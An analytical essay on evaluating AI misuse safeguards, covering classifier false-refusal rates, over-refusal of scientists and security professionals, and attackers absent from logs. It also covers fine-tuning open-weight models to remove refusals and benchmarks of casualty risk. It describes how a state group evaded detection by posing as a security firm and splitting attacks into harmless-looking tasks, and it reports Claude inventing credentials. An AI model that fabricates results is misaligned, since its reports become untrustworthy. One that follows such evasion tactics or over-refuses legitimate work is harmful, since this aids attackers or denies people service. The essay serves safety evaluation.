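An attack counts as a high-risk vulnerability if it gets answers to more than five of eight questions, each with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give. Attackers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the final system and found no universal jailbreak. The system's refusal rate comes from a shadow deployment on Claude Sonnet 4.5's traffic in December 2025, in which the filter scored live requests without acting on them.

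The clearest result is the saving in computing, as Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* puts the overhead at about 1%. The same post describes the 0.05% refusal rate as an 87% drop from the first version's 0.38%. That is harder to accept, because the older figure is a share of conversations and the newer one is a share of queries. If a conversation contains five queries on average, 0.05% of queries could mean up to 0.25% of conversations, a drop of about a third. The comparison in the table also gives a drop of about a third, from 0.073% to 0.050%, and by that measure the final system refuses more than the two before it.

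The 87% figure may also understate the drop in refusals, because the 0.38% was for chemical weapons alone. The newer filters cover all four kinds of weapon, for which the older method refused about 1.74%. Refusals have probably fallen a good deal since early 2025, but 87% isn't a measurement of how much.

The evidence that the final system is the hardest to break is also weak. If it were just as easy to break as the previous generation, attackers would have found an average of 3.7 high-risk vulnerabilities in 198,000 queries, and one or none about 12% of the time. Attackers' queries also aren't independent, so the real uncertainty is larger.

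According to a footnote, no bounty hunter found a universal jailbreak for the two-stage system, but expert attackers outside the bounty programme did, with substantial effort and automated tools. The bounty hunters' failure to find one therefore did not mean that stronger attackers would also fail.

### One correct block in a hundred

If harmful requests are rare enough, most of the requests that even a very accurate filter blocks will be harmless. The example service from the first section receives 10 weapons requests among 1,000,000. Suppose its filter catches 95% of them, as the improved classifiers did with synthetic attacks, and wrongly flags 0.1% of everything else, the rate to which Cunningham and colleagues calibrated several of their systems on WildChat. It would then block about 1,000 harmless requests and 9 or 10 weapons requests.

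- Weapons requests blocked: 10 × 0.95 = 9.5
- Harmless requests blocked: 999,990 × 0.001 ≈ 1,000
- Share of blocks that are correct: 9.5 / 1,009.5 ≈ 0.9%

(For simplicity, the other harmful requests on the service count as harmless here, because a weapons filter isn't meant to stop them.)

Catching all ten would barely help, since the share would still be just under 1%. The false-flag rate and the prevalence of weapons requests matter far more. With the catch rate held at 95%, other false-flag rates give these results:

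| Harmless requests flagged | Blocked per million requests | Share of blocks that are correct |
|---|---|---|
| 44% | 440,000 | 0.002% |
| 0.38% | 3,800 | 0.25% |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 0.9% |
| 0.05% | 500 | 1.9% |
| 0.001% | 10 | 49% |

Half the filter's blocks would be correct only if it wrongly blocked no more than about one in 105,000 harmless requests. None of Anthropic's published rates is close to that.

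Neither kind of test can replace the other. A random sample of this service's traffic will rarely include a weapons request, so it is useless for estimating the 95% detection rate, and the attack set can't be used to estimate the 0.1% false positive rate because it contains no ordinary users. Counting all 1,009 flags as weapons requests would overestimate their prevalence a hundredfold.

### Why a developer may accept this

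The filter's benefit depends on what the chatbot would have done without it. In the example, the chatbot gives unsafe answers to half of all weapons requests, so it would have done so for five of the ten. If the filter catches those five as reliably as the others, it prevents 4.75 unsafe answers and causes 1,000 false refusals, or about 210 false refusals for each unsafe answer prevented.

The trade is worthwhile if one unsafe answer about weapons is on average worse than 210 false refusals. Suppose, as before, that one such answer in 10,000 contributes to an attack. The attack would then have to be worse than 2.1 million false refusals. At five minutes of lost time each, that is about 175,000 hours, or a year's work for 88 people. An attack that killed dozens of people would be far worse. The 1 in 10,000 is an invented number, but the conclusion would change only if it were far too high.

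Developers can also make each block less disruptive to users. According to *Anthropic запретила Opus 5.5 помогать в разработке LLM* (2026), a report on the Russian technology site iXBT, a request that sets off the biology classifiers on Claude Opus 5.5 goes by default to the older Opus 5. Only users who have turned this fallback off are blocked. With the fallback on, a falsely flagged user still has access to a good model. The fallback also makes the filter less effective against a real attacker, who loses only what the newer model adds to the older one.

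Repeated flags are more informative than single ones, but false flags tend to fall on the same users. If they fell at random, a filter with a 0.1% false-positive rate would flag a harmless user three times in a row only once in a billion tries. In practice, a toxicologist may set it off every working day, and a system that treats repeated flags as suspicious will subject the toxicologist to the most scrutiny.

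### Who gets refused

The five-minute estimate also makes the unrealistic assumption that false flags are spread evenly across users. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that 1% of the example service's requests are harmless questions about chemistry or biology, and that these attract 800 of the 1,000 false flags. People asking those questions would have 8% of their requests blocked, and everybody else 0.02%, though the average would still be 0.1%. Sharma and colleagues did find a more noticeable rise in false refusals on harmless chemistry questions than on general traffic, so some concentration is real.

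Scientists and security professionals can object that a filter aimed at the worst case makes their legitimate work harder, although they are the people least likely to be amateurs. The prototype's 44% refusal rate is the extreme case, but nobody had to use that system. The restrictions on Claude Opus 5.5, released in September 2026, are a better test because they apply to paying customers. Help Net Security's *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts costs and adds safeguards for autonomous AI* (2026) reports that Anthropic reroutes most cybersecurity tasks to the older Opus 4.8. Organisations whose biological research triggers the safeguards can apply to a Life Sciences Verification Program. An established laboratory can presumably handle the application more easily than a graduate student working alone.

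In its *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5, Anthropic writes that it has chosen a "temporarily wider safety margin against jailbreaks" on its cyber classifiers while it works to reduce their false positives. The company thus acknowledges that it is accepting more false refusals to guard against rare but severe misuse.

### The system cards' own figures

The same card reports that Opus 5.5 "rarely over-refused benign requests". This is compatible with the previous statement if it describes the model and the previous one describes the filter on top of it. The model can then rarely refuse requests when tested alone while the product often reroutes them, and a security professional using the product is affected by both.

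Anthropic's standard tests use single requests, some that violate its policies and some that are harmless. For the violating requests, it reports a harmless response rate, which is one minus the failure rate. In August 2025, it reported 98.76% for Claude Opus 4.1, up from 97.27% for Opus 4. By early 2026, scores were so close to perfect that Anthropic added one harder, experimental set of each kind of request to its system card for Opus 4.6.

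*Section 8*, a third-party summary of the card for Claude Mythos Preview, shows the two measures moving against each other.

| Model | Harmless responses to violating requests | Refusals of harmless requests |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 99.27% | 0.71% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 97.84% | 0.06% |

Mythos Preview refused harmless requests about a twelfth as often as Opus 4.6 but failed on violating requests about three times as often. Almost all of the extra failures concerned illegal drugs, where it failed more than 25% of the time, compared with less than 5% for Opus 4.6. That increase of over 20 percentage points raised the overall failure rate by 1.4 points, so illegal drugs can have had at most about 7% of the weight. Mythos Preview would look considerably worse on a service where drug questions are common.

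Opus 5.5 had a slightly lower harmless response rate than Opus 5, again mainly because of requests about illegal substances. In longer conversations it did better on biological weapons and worse on surveillance and influence operations. Someone who cares mostly about the gravest harm would call that an improvement, but a frequency-weighted score could easily fall, since requests to track a person are probably far more common than requests for a pathogen.

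The tradeoff between refusing malicious requests and helping with legitimate ones is even clearer in coding and security work. In June 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 5 refused malicious cyber requests much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6 but also refused more legitimate ones. When Anthropic tested Opus 5.5 as an agent without production safeguards, it helped with legitimate and dual-use security tasks more often than any other model tested and refused malicious requests least often. Some models do well on both counts, at least in simpler tests. Anthropic reported in July 2026 that Opus 5 combined high harmless response rates on single requests with one of the lowest over-refusal rates of any recent model.

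The results for Opus 5.5 suggest that the model itself is permissive and that refusals come from the classifiers. This lets a company loosen a classifier for a verified customer without retraining the model. However, comparing models' own refusal rates will miss much of what users experience.

### Counting false refusals where they fall

The usual reply to the objection is that developers should count false refusals on real traffic, not on invented prompts or anecdotes. This reply is good but incomplete. Test sets of harmless requests tend to use borderline topics on purpose, so their refusal rates exaggerate what a typical user sees. On real traffic, the final system in Cunningham and colleagues' comparison would stop one query in 2,000, which most users would rarely notice.

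But an average over traffic can hide the blocking of a small group of users, just as it can hide rare harms. If virologists send one request in 10,000, a filter could block every one of them and add only 0.01 percentage points to the refusal rate. Researchers who are refused often enough also take their work elsewhere, so their later requests are never counted. And a count of blocked requests leaves out those that a weaker model answered.

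The remedy is to sample each field separately. A random sample of 5,000 requests from the example service would include about 50 harmless chemistry or biology questions, perhaps four of them falsely flagged. A deliberate sample of 1,000 such questions would measure an 8% false-flag rate to within about two percentage points, and the developer could still weight the result by these questions' true share of traffic. Sharma and colleagues did something similar when they checked WildChat's harmless chemistry questions on their own.

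Deciding which flags are false is difficult because a vaccine laboratory and someone trying to build a weapon can ask an identical question about how a virus binds to human cells. Verification programmes could help. Nearly every flag on a verified laboratory's requests is a mistake, so the flag rate among those customers would estimate how often the classifier stops real scientists. This rate would probably be the most useful figure Anthropic could add to its next system card.

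## Capable actors who are missing from the logs

Scientists leave a service when its filter refuses them too often, but people planning serious harm have a stronger reason to leave. They know that the provider of a monitored service can read what they type, close their accounts and call the police. If the most capable of them are also the most careful, the logs will underrepresent the requests that could do the most damage. This is the best argument for worst-case weighting, because collecting more traffic doesn't correct the problem.

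Survey statisticians correct for under-counted groups by giving each respondent from those groups more weight. If people under 30 answer a telephone survey half as often as everyone else, the statistician counts each young respondent twice. A developer could weight logs the same way. If careful attackers were ten times less likely than careless ones to use a service, each careful attacker in the logs could count as ten. But this doesn't work if no careful attackers use the service, because the logs then contain none to weight.

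Weighting also fails when the group is nearly absent from the log, as importance sampling does when its sampler almost never produces some kind of failure. Suppose there are three careful attackers and each has a 10% chance of using the service. There is a 73% chance (0.9³) that none of them appears in the log, in which case the weighted estimate of their number is zero. If one appears, the estimate is ten. The developer would also need to know the 10% figure, which can't be learned from the log.

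Logs that omit attackers who use other tools still accurately record the harm a hosted service does, as long as those attackers stay away. But if a new model is so much better than the alternatives that they accept the risk of being watched, the developer will have based its forecast on logs from before they came. The developer can also miss attackers who already use the service but disguise their requests, or who use a part of it that the developer leaves out of its sample. If the developer publishes the model's weights, attackers can run the model without using the service, so their absence from the logs doesn't show that the model isn't helping them.

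### What the samples leave out

The two main traffic samples in this literature probably miss careful attackers. Someone planning an attack might click through WildChat's consent screens without reading them, but a careful attacker would be unlikely to use a chatbot that publishes its users' conversations.

For their simulations of ChatGPT, Williams and colleagues used only conversations from people who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. They excluded Temporary Chats, Enterprise accounts, conversations with attachments, employees' conversations, and everything sent through Codex or the API (the interface through which other software calls the model). They say their rates best represent the conversations that remain. Most of the exclusions protect privacy or reflect technical limits, and they make little difference to an estimate of how often ChatGPT flatters people. They matter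 more for an estimate of serious misuse, because people with something to hide are more likely to turn off data sharing.

The omitted products may also be the ones that capable attackers prefer. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) analyzed 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026, and found that 80% had misused Claude Code, the company's coding agent. If attackers on OpenAI's models behave similarly, they will mostly use Codex, and a sample of ChatGPT conversations will miss much of what they do. Williams and colleagues did replay Codex sessions separately, but those sessions came from OpenAI's own staff.

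Developers may still monitor traffic that they leave out of a simulation. Anthropic's risk scores for banned accounts draw on activity across its chat service, Claude Code and the API. So a developer may have evidence about capable actors that its published failure rates don't reflect.

### Attackers who came anyway

The claim that capable actors avoid monitored services is too strong as it stands. In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected an espionage operation by a group that it calls GTG-1002 and attributes to the Chinese state. According to Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), the group was well resourced and targeted about 30 organisations, among them technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions. It estimates that Claude did 80–90% of the tactical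 work, while people chose the targets and approved the main steps. (Claude also invented some of its results, including credentials that didn't work, so the operators had to check everything.)

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. One group, GTG-20006, targeted more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and the rest of Europe. Anthropic says its attribution is consistent with public reporting that links GTG-20006 to Midnight Blizzard, a Russian espionage group. The report also covers commercial spyware vendors, state propaganda institutions and biological misuse. According to an Associated Press story carried by WDBO, Anthropic said it had blocked research that could have led to biological weapons.

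These groups could have used open-weight models, which already existed and which nobody monitors, but presumably they judged Claude worth the risk of discovery. That risk is fairly small for hackers, since a banned operator can open another account and a government that employs hackers is unlikely to arrest them for hacking. Someone planning a biological attack from within reach of the police has far more to lose. The hacking cases are therefore good evidence that capable hackers will use a monitored model, but weaker evidence that people planning biological attacks will.

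GTG-1002 also shows how an attacker can be present in the logs and still go uncounted. Its operators told Claude they worked for legitimate security firms, and their software split each attack into small technical tasks that looked legitimate on their own. In a deployment simulation, a grader labels only the last answer in a conversation, so it would probably have passed most of these tasks as ordinary security testing.

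Sorting requests by type wouldn't have helped much either. Guru and colleagues scored each account's risk from 0 to 100 and gave GTG-1002 100. Yet it used 30 of the techniques in a standard catalogue of attack methods, fewer than several low-risk accounts used (the median was 16). It stood out because its software chained the steps together with little human involvement. A frequency-weighted score that counts kinds of request has no category for this kind of automation.

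### Who gets caught

Caught attackers are a biased sample of attackers. An account is among the 832 only if its owner used Claude, Anthropic noticed the abuse, and the investigators learned enough to describe the methods. Suppose that 100 careless and 100 careful attackers use a service, and the provider catches 80% of the first group and 10% of the second. It will ban 80 careless attackers and 10 careful ones. Someone who generalized from the banned accounts would conclude that about nine in ten attackers are careless, when the true share is half.

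The sustained pace of GTG-1002's operation eventually led to its detection. At its peak, the group made thousands of requests, several per second. Someone seeking help with a weapon might well need only a few good answers over several months, which would give a provider much less to notice.

Gaps in detection also affect trends. Among the 832 accounts, the share that Guru and colleagues rated medium risk or higher rose from 33% in the first half of the year to 56% in the second. They acknowledge that better detection may explain part of the rise, though they also saw more attackers asking for help operating inside networks they had already broken into.

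Some attackers appear in the logs under someone else's name. Criminals who Anthropic suspects belong to the ShinyHunters extortion group stole AI keys from a victim's software vendors and used one of the keys for about three weeks to attack other organisations. Their requests would have looked like the key owner's traffic, and they came through an API, which OpenAI's simulations omit.

Anthropic found no malicious cyber activity on its most capable models, Claude Fable and Mythos, and says that safeguards greatly reduce Mythos's ability to do harmful cyber tasks. Attackers may have chosen other models because of such safeguards, but Anthropic would also have found nothing if the few who used Fable and Mythos were too careful to catch. Each detected case is evidence that capable actors sometimes use monitored services, but no number of detected cases puts an upper limit on how many stay away.

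### An evaluation with no traffic

Anyone who wants to avoid monitoring can download an open-weight model and run it privately. The provider can't see the requests, ban the user or withdraw the model. How tempting this is depends on how much worse the open model is than the monitored ones. OpenAI produced some evidence on this gap in August 2025, while deciding whether to publish the weights of gpt-oss-120b.

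OpenAI's gpt-oss had no traffic to replay before its release, and past ChatGPT logs would have been a poor substitute, because anyone with the weights can change the model. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins et al., 2025) criticises earlier open releases for reporting how often the published version refuses unsafe prompts. Wallace and colleagues tried to measure how dangerous a determined attacker could make gpt-oss.

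Wallace and colleagues assumed an attacker with technical expertise, good training infrastructure, the ability to collect specialised data, and a computing budget of perhaps seven figures in dollars. This attacker could not build a comparable model from scratch but could do a lot of further training on an existing one. The researchers then took the attacker's role, using OpenAI's own training methods. They produced one version that no longer refused requests, and others that they had also trained to be as capable as possible in biology or in hacking. OpenAI did not release any of these versions.

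A refusal rate is the wrong measure here because the model's refusals would not have stopped the attacker whom the study assumed. The released model scored zero on a set of written questions about the stages of creating a biological threat because it refused to answer. After the extra training, it scored above the expert baseline of about 20%.

Wallace and colleagues compared the altered model with three competing open-weight models (DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking) and with OpenAI's own closed model, o3.

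| | Biology | Hacking |
|---|---|---|
| Against o3 | Slightly better on one internal test, worse on the others; similar on average in outside tests | Worse on every test |
| Against open-weight rivals | Generally the most capable, often by a small margin | Not compared |
| Against human experts | Above the baseline on some written questions, below it on finding errors in laboratory protocols | No human baseline |

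OpenAI had released o3 less than four months earlier. This evidence suggests that someone interested in biology lost little capability by using an open model instead of o3, provided they could afford the extra training, while a hacker lost more. Neither the altered gpt-oss nor o3 completed any exercise in simulated networks without hints. On professional-level hacking puzzles, the altered model would have needed an estimated 367 attempts per puzzle to solve 75% of them. Wallace and colleagues think a well-funded group could afford that many attempts when searching public code for flaws, but that needing so many would probably deter someone trying to stay hidden on a live system.

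OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) explains how OpenAI used the tests in deciding whether to release the model. OpenAI asked whether attackers could train the model to reach its "High" capability level, which in biology means giving novices meaningful help to create known threats. It also asked whether the release would significantly advance what open models could do in biology. Its Safety Advisory Group reviewed the tests and concluded that the altered model did not reach High in hacking or in biology and chemistry. OpenAI also found that another open model already scored at or near gpt-oss's level on most biology tests, and it published the weights.

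The comparison with other open models has an advantage that is easy to miss, which is that it can avoid the question of how many attackers there are. The harm that a release adds is roughly

added harm = number of attempts × (chance of success with the new model − chance without it) × damage per success

If the difference in the brackets is close to zero, the number of attempts hardly matters. But Wallace and colleagues say that gpt-oss may add a small amount of biological capability, and a small difference multiplied by an unknown number of attempts gives an unknown result.

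A series of releases can also pass this test one by one and still add up to a large change. If each new open model scores three points above the best existing one, no single release is a significant advance, but ten of them raise the score by 30 points. Wallace and colleagues recognise this problem and advise developers to look at absolute risk too.

Their estimates could be wrong in either direction. They didn't give the rival models the same extra training, so the comparison probably overstates how dangerous gpt-oss is relative to its rivals. But they used fairly little training data and simple tools, and a real attacker might add back the hazardous documents that OpenAI had filtered out of the original training data. They also predicted that even small open models might reach High if progress continued at a similar pace.

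### Expert questions without an expert

Other worst-case-weighted tests are based on a threat model instead of traffic. A threat model describes who might cause harm, by what route and with what resources. The one behind *SOSBENCH* (Jiang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) has little detail. The benchmark tests whether models refuse dangerous requests that take scientific knowledge to understand. The researchers took the names of hazardous substances and concepts from government and international regulations, looked up technical synonyms, and inserted both into harmful requests. A language model then rewrote the requests to vary them. The final set has 3,000 prompts, 500 each for chemistry, biology, medicine, pharmacology, physics and psychology.

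Of the 26 models tested, DeepSeek-R1 violated policy in 84.9% of its answers and GPT-4.1 in 50.3%. Both models are old now, but these rates are very high for a test of plain requests without jailbreaks. They suggest that some safety training depends on recognising common words for dangerous things.

The prompts don't represent the requests of capable actors. Replacing an everyday name with a formula makes a request sound expert, but anybody with a search engine can do it. Jiang and colleagues also filtered prompts using three small, weakly safeguarded models, favouring those that got harmful answers. This removes requests that no model could answer, but it also tends to remove requests that are too difficult for a small model, which a real expert might send.

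SOSBench classifies 41% of its prompts as concerning illegal behaviour in general, 26% unlicensed advice and high-risk decisions, 15% misinformation, 12% self-harm, and 4% violence and terrorism. Refusing every prompt in the last group would improve a model's score by at most four points, so SOSBench covers severe misuse but gives it little weight. Its equal split between six sciences is as arbitrary as the equal weights in other benchmarks.

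The score is the failure rate given that somebody asks, so the number of attackers doesn't affect it. That makes it hard to dispute but also hard to act on. It also leaves out what happens after the model answers. In biology, *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) finds large gains from AI in supplying information, where some tests are already saturated, and substantial gains in design. For the whole chain from idea to harm, the measured gains are low and uncertain, and they don't rise steadily with each new generation of models. The score on one virology problem-solving test rose from about 30% for a 2024 model to about 52% for a 2026 model, while the reported help with biological tasks was still only "modest".

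### Thirty attackers a year

Kim and Potluri (2025), in *Monte Carlo Expected Threat (MOCET) Scoring*, try to get all the way from a model's answer to a number of casualties. They assume an untrained person who follows the model's instructions without checking them. Their score has three parts:

1. An estimate, for each step in the instructions, of the chance that it works. This comes from comparing the step with quiz questions whose answers are known to be right or wrong.
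2. The product of those chances, which is the chance that the whole attempt succeeds.
3. The average number of people killed or injured in past attacks with the same agent.

Multiplying the first two parts by the third gives the expected casualties per attempt. Kim and Potluri then multiply by 30, the number of mass murders they count in the United States in 2017, to get a yearly total. They apply this method to a version of Meta's small Llama 3 8B with weakened safeguards.

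| | Sarin | Anthrax |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of success, MOCET | 0.82% | 1.18% |
| Chance of success, two experts | 0.5% | 16.5% |
| Average casualties in past attacks | 2,315 | 49.6 |
| Expected casualties per attempt | 18.9 | 0.58 |
| Expected casualties per year, 30 attempts | 568 | 17.5 |

The yearly totals are proportional to the 30, and nothing in the model's behaviour supports that number. It amounts to assuming that everyone who committed a mass murder in 2017 would have tried a chemical or biological weapon instead. Kim and Potluri's own list contains five major sarin attacks since 1975, about one a decade. At that rate the total for sarin would be 1.9 casualties a year, 300 times lower. (The list leaves out failed attempts, so the true rate of attempts must be higher than one a decade. How much higher is the unknown.)

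Even if the estimate of 30 attackers were right, the 568 expected casualties would not be the harm that the model adds. Kim and Potluri note that an average gun attack causes 18.86 casualties, so if the same 30 people used sarin instead of guns, the expected total would rise from 566 to 568.

The severity figure is also doubtful for this threat model. The Japanese sect Aum Shinrikyo killed around 20 people in its sarin attacks in Matsumoto and on the Tokyo underground. Most of the 1,875 deaths on the list must come from much larger attacks, presumably by armies, which an untrained person wouldn't match. For anthrax, the two experts put the chance of success at 14 times the automatic estimate, which would raise the yearly total from 17.5 to about 245.

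Kim and Potluri say that the score is robust because a 10% spread in the chances of the individual steps changes the result by only about 1%. That 1% is the error from replacing unequal chances with their average. If the average itself is 10% too high, the error compounds over 20 steps and makes the result 6.7 times too high. Kim and Potluri do ask readers to treat the score as an order-of-magnitude estimate, and suggest that it is reliable for comparing safety measures. Using it for comparison seems more defensible, because the 30 and the casualty figures cancel out in the ratio of two scores for the same agent.

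### Turning attackers' effort into risk

*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) makes the unknown number explicit. A safety case is a structured argument that a system's risk is below some limit. This one is for a hypothetical assistant that would be dangerous without safeguards and runs on a monitored service. It starts from how long skilled testers need to get round the safeguards, which a developer can measure.

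The testers work through a list of harmful requests, and the developer records how many each tester gets answered over time. The testers keep their accounts during this main test, but each time the service would have banned a tester, the developer adds the time it would take to get a new account to that tester's hours. A separate team measures that time by trying to get around the identity checks.

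An "uplift model" then converts the time into risk. Threat experts estimate how likely an attempt is to succeed after a given amount of work, with and without the assistant, and how long people persist before giving up. Safeguards use up some of that time. If an attacker loses two weeks to evading them, three months of effort achieves only what eleven weeks would have achieved with an unguarded assistant. The yearly risk is

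risk = attempts per year × damage per success × average chance of success

where the average runs over how long different people persist. The risk that the assistant adds is this figure minus the same figure for a world without it. (In the paper, the formula for a world without the assistant contains the success curve for the unguarded assistant, evidently a misprint.)

Here is an example with invented numbers.

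| Time before giving up | Share of attempts | No assistant | Assistant, no safeguards | Assistant with safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 60% | 0% | 0.1% | 0% |
| 3 months | 30% | 0.1% | 1% | 0.4% |
| 12 months | 10% | 1% | 5% | 3% |
| Average chance of success | | 0.13% | 0.86% | 0.42% |

If there are ten attempts a year and each success kills 1,000 people, the expected deaths per year are 13 without the assistant, 42 with a guarded one and 86 with an unguarded one. The guarded assistant adds 29 expected deaths a year and the unguarded one adds 73, so the safeguards remove 60% of the added risk, whatever the number of attempts.

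The decision to release depends on the number of attempts. If the developer's limit is ten added deaths a year, the guarded assistant passes with three attempts a year (8.7 deaths) and fails with four (11.6). Testing the AI model can't show which number is right. The estimate comes from surveying experts, whose knowledge of past attempts has the same gaps as everyone else's. Clymer and colleagues call their risk calculation a toy model with highly uncertain parameters. They argue that an uncertain model is usually better than none, and that developers can choose cautious values, though values that are too cautious would raise false alarms and burden companies needlessly.

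The number of attempts in their model is also the same whatever the assistant can do. A good assistant might lead people to make attempts they would never have made without it, and then even the 60% would be unreliable.

A more basic limitation is that the attackers in the model are novices, with little relevant experience and less than $30,000. The safety case relies on expert judgment for its claim that the assistant can't add serious risk in any other way. Capable actors are therefore missing from this evaluation too, this time by assumption. Modeling only novices makes the tests much easier to interpret, because a developer can hire testers who are better than novices at getting around safeguards, but it is harder to hire testers who are better than a state's intelligence service. Criminals with a stolen key could also skip the identity checks that are supposed to slow them down.

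Clymer and colleagues also rely on speed. The developer they describe keeps testing after release and promises to fix any dangerous weakness within a month. In one simulation, a method that defeats all the safeguards becomes public, and the risk takes three months to cross the limit because novices need that long to use the method. They leave faster threats as an open question. Some hackers are already faster. One of the breaches that Anthropic described in September 2026 took only hours from first access to bulk theft.

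## Choosing which failures to train against

A developer who finds a weakness usually tries to fix it with more training, and a training set gives weights to kinds of request just as a test does. The example service from the first section receives 68,010 harmful requests, 10 of which ask for help with a biological weapon. A random sample of 10,000 training examples from those requests would include about 8,800 for sexual content, 1,200 about violence and one or two about biological weapons. About one in five such samples would include no biological weapons requests.

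The obvious way to train against weapons failures is to add more weapons requests to the training data. Unlike an evaluator, a developer doesn't have to correct for the extra examples afterwards, because the aim is to change the model's behaviour, not to estimate anything. But the developer still makes a judgment about how much weapons failures matter when choosing how many examples to add and what quantity the training should reduce.

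### Average, worst group and tail

Training lowers a number called the loss, which is higher the worse the model's answer to a request is. Suppose there are N requests in several groups, and the average losses of the groups are L₁, L₂ and so on. A developer could try to minimise any of three totals:

average loss = (sum of all N losses) / N

worst-group loss = the largest of L₁, L₂, …

tail loss at level α = the mean of the αN largest losses

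The tail loss is usually called conditional value at risk, a term from finance. To compare the three on the example service, suppose a safe answer has a loss of 0, a failure on sexual content or violence has a loss of 1, and a weapons failure has a loss of 1,000. Fix A halves the failure rate on sexual content, and fix B cuts the failure rate on weapons from 50% to 1%.

| | Before | After fix A | After fix B |
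|---|---|---|---|
| Average loss | 0.218 | 0.151 | 0.146 |
| Worst-group loss | 500 | 500 | 10 |
| Tail loss, worst 5% | 2.47 | 2.47 | 1.03 |

The average loss only slightly favors fix B, because the severity ratio of 1,000 is just above 918, the ratio at which the two fixes prevent equal harm. The worst-group loss and the tail loss both strongly favor B. Fix A doesn't change the tail loss, because the worst 5% is 3,400 requests and more than 3,400 would still fail after it. If every failure had a loss of 1, the tail loss would be 1 in all three columns, so a tail objective can't distinguish the fixes here without a severity scale.

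The average loss can also fall while the worst failures become more common. This would happen if a round of training halved the sexual-content failures but raised the weapons failures from five to nine. *Safe RLHF*, a popular method, trains a model to be helpful while limiting the expected cost of its unsafe answers. *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation* (2026) objects that limiting the expected cost gives no guarantee about the tail. It proposes comparing the whole distribution of costs with that of a reference model. At every level of cost, the new model should be no more likely than the reference to exceed it, which would rule out lowering the average by making the worst failures more common.

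Worst-group loss protects a small group only if someone has defined that group. If the ten weapons requests were in a "biology" category with thousands of homework questions, the category's average loss would be low even if the model failed on all ten. Worst-group loss also ignores group size, so if the group with the highest loss can't be improved, improvements in other groups won't lower the worst-group loss, however large those groups are.

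Tail loss doesn't require dividing the data into groups, but someone has to choose α, the fraction of worst cases to average over. At 100%, tail loss is the ordinary average, and as α approaches zero, it approaches the loss on the single worst case. Tail loss also concentrates training on whatever the grader scores as worst, including cases it wrongly scores as very bad.

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a second model trained on people's preferences scores a model's answers, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (2026) describes a risk-averse form of RLHF that maximises the average score of the lowest-scoring α share of answers, instead of the average over all of them.

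None of these objectives can give weight to a failure that never appears during training. In RLHF, the model generates the answers it is trained on, and it may rarely produce its worst ones. *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference* (2025) presents a method that samples low-scoring answers more often, so that training corrects rare failures more often. This helps with rare answers to a given request, but the developer still has to find the rare requests.

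### Searching traffic for rare cases

*A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World* (Markov, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI built a classifier to flag harmful text. Only 0.04% of sampled user prompts involved self-harm and 0.017% involved hateful threats, so OpenAI used active learning, in which the current version of a model helps choose the examples that people label next.

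They drew a large random sample of traffic, scored it with the latest classifier, and selected messages in three ways:

- some at random, so that part of the data still resembled traffic
- some from those with a high score in a harm category
- some from those with a score near 0.5, where the classifier was least certain

They then pooled the selections and reweighted them by the square root of the number of messages in each metadata group, so a group with 100 times as many messages as another counted ten times as much.

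To measure the benefit, they trained one classifier with this strategy and another with random sampling. Both started from 6,000 labelled public examples. In each of three rounds, they scored 500,000 messages from traffic and added about 2,000 to the training set.

| Share of selected messages | Random sampling | Active learning |
|---|---|---|
| Any harmful category | 3.4% | about 40% |
| Sexual content | 1.49% | 25.53% |
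| Self-harm | 0.09% | 1.85% |
| Hateful threats | 0.03% | 0.67% |

At these rates, 6,000 randomly chosen messages would contain about two hateful threats, and 6,000 chosen by active learning would contain about 40. The classifier trained with active learning improved more in every category, and Markov and colleagues report gains of up to tenfold for rare ones. They measured performance by the area under the precision-recall curve, which can't exceed 1, so a tenfold gain means the starting score was at most 0.1. Their validation set was about 5,500 messages from traffic. If they chose them at random, only one or two would have been hateful threats, and a gain measured on so few would be mostly noise.

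Some subcategories still had very few examples after several rounds of active learning. For these, Markov and colleagues had GPT-3 write more examples, which people then labelled, and this helped. But adding twice as many unchecked machine-written examples as there were labelled ones made the classifier worse.

OpenAI replaced the classifier in September 2024 with one built on GPT-4o, and still offers the new one to developers. OpenAI's *Upgrading the Moderation API with our new multimodal moderation model* (2024) reports that the new model also judges images, covers advice on wrongdoing, and scored 42% better on a test in 40 languages. The training method has changed less than the model. OpenAI's *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2026) describes a continuous loop of real-world data, active learning, expert labels and targeted synthetic examples.

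The same document gives scores for 13 categories, and every severe or specific subcategory scores below its parent. Harassment scores 0.832 and threatening harassment 0.637, while self-harm scores 0.841 and self-harm instructions 0.673. Part of the gap arises because this measure tends to be lower for rarer categories, but the ordering is still undesirable.

Another approach doesn't need examples. OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard models take a written policy along with the text and reason about whether the text violates it. *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) recommends this for risks that have too few samples to train a good classifier, which seems to fit weapons requests well. But OpenAI also found that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good labels can still do better.

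### What WildJailbreak's four groups contributed

Developers can also take attack methods from real traffic and have a language model write the requests. Jiang, Rao and colleagues (2024) did this in *WILDTEAMING at Scale*, starting from WildChat and LMSYS-Chat-1M. They selected single-exchange conversations that OpenAI's moderation service had flagged, then kept the roughly 16,850 prompts that drew a harmful answer from a lightly trained model. They identified 35 jailbreak tactics by hand and used GPT-4 to look for more. It found about 105,000 instances of tactics, such as putting a content warning in front of a harmful request, in 5,700 clusters.

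The collection's first filter was the service that grew out of Markov and colleagues' classifier. The collection therefore excludes any tactic that hid a request well enough to escape that filter, and those are the tactics a defender would most like to know about.

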